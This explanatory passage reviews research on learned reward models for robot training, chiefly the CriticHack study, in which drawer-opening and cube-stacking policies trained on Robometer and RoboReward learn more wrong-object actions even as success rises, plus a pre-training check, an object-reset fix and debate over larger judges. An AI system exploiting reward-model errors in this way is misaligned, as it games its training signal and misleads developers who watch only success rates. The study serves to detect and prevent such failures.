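All these tests use recorded videos, so no agent is searching for errors in the reward model. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added such an agent. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the upper drawer was already partly open. Its policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in another 14.1%. The team then trained this policy on frozen reward models for 5,040 attempts per run and checked the results in the simulator.

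| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The results also held on a real robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the true reward. The success rate rose in both cases, so a developer who tracked only that would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

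A standard accuracy test would not have revealed a problem either. Given one random success and one random failure from the initial policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85.0% of the time. When the failure was an opened upper drawer, it did so only 53.9% of the time, but these cases made up only about 17% of the failures and so had little effect on the average. For the other failures, the figure was about 91%.

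Training with Robometer can make wrong-drawer failures more common even if Robometer scores them below successes. Its average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies an average of about 0.18 for other failures. If every attempt received its group's average score, then under the optimal policy for a KL penalty with β = 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for the attempts it can replace.

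Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that developers can run before training. A person or a simulator labels a few hundred attempts by the initial policy, and the developer compares the average predicted reward for each kind of failure with that of the attempts it competes with. Their predictions were right in all nine studies, and they made seven of these predictions before training. In one version of a cube-stacking task, for example, they predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, and the share of such attempts rose from 20% to 69%. In two other versions they predicted no increase, and the share fell to zero. With stronger optimisation, wrong-object failures can even replace successes if they have the highest scores, as happened in two runs of a simplified version of the drawer task.

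The failure seems to come from how the reward model links words to objects. When the team changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its training had included videos paired with instructions from other tasks, but two randomly chosen tasks usually differ in more obvious ways than which drawer the robot opens. Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples of a robot performing the right action on another object in the same scene.

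One repair needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returned every object the instruction did not mention to its original place and rendered the images again. Robometer then scored the new images. With this change, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1 points. In the stacking task, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The method requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, though policies trained this way also did well on the real robot.

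### How far larger judges help

Several results suggest that larger pretrained reward models will reduce the problem. A robot learned to kneel only when the largest CLIP model supplied its reward, larger versions of Llama 2 produced better NetHack agents, and larger reward models lost accuracy more slowly in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Among the general-purpose models that compared two frames of robot video, the more capable Claude models scored higher, with Macro-F1 scores of 0.603 for Opus 5.5, 0.553 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.509 for Haiku 5.5.

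Increasing size alone did little to improve the specialised robot models, however. RynnValue scored 0.509 with 4 billion parameters and 0.511 with 8 billion. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that more parameters will not close the gaps and that the models need, among other things, training on real failures. The type of task may also explain part of the difference. Kneeling is visible in a single image, whereas judging whether a robot opened the right drawer requires comparing the image with the details of an instruction.

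Researchers also disagree about how much a fixed benchmark reveals. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models and reports that better accuracy on its benchmark led to better results after reinforcement learning, in simulation and on real robots. It also found large and uneven gaps in accuracy between kinds of robot and between scenes. The first finding is compatible with the drawer experiment, where training on either reward model raised the success rate. A benchmark can predict how much a policy will improve and still miss a failure that grows at the same time. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* reported less favourable results for language models.

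Luo and colleagues' check avoids part of this weakness because it uses the policy's own attempts, but it suits a policy that already has some skill. An agent with random weights would hardly ever open any drawer, so its first few hundred attempts would probably include no wrong-drawer failures to score. The developer would have to repeat the check as the agent improved, with someone labelling new attempts each time. Pretraining would therefore reduce the human labelling needed to train an agent from scratch, but would not eliminate it.
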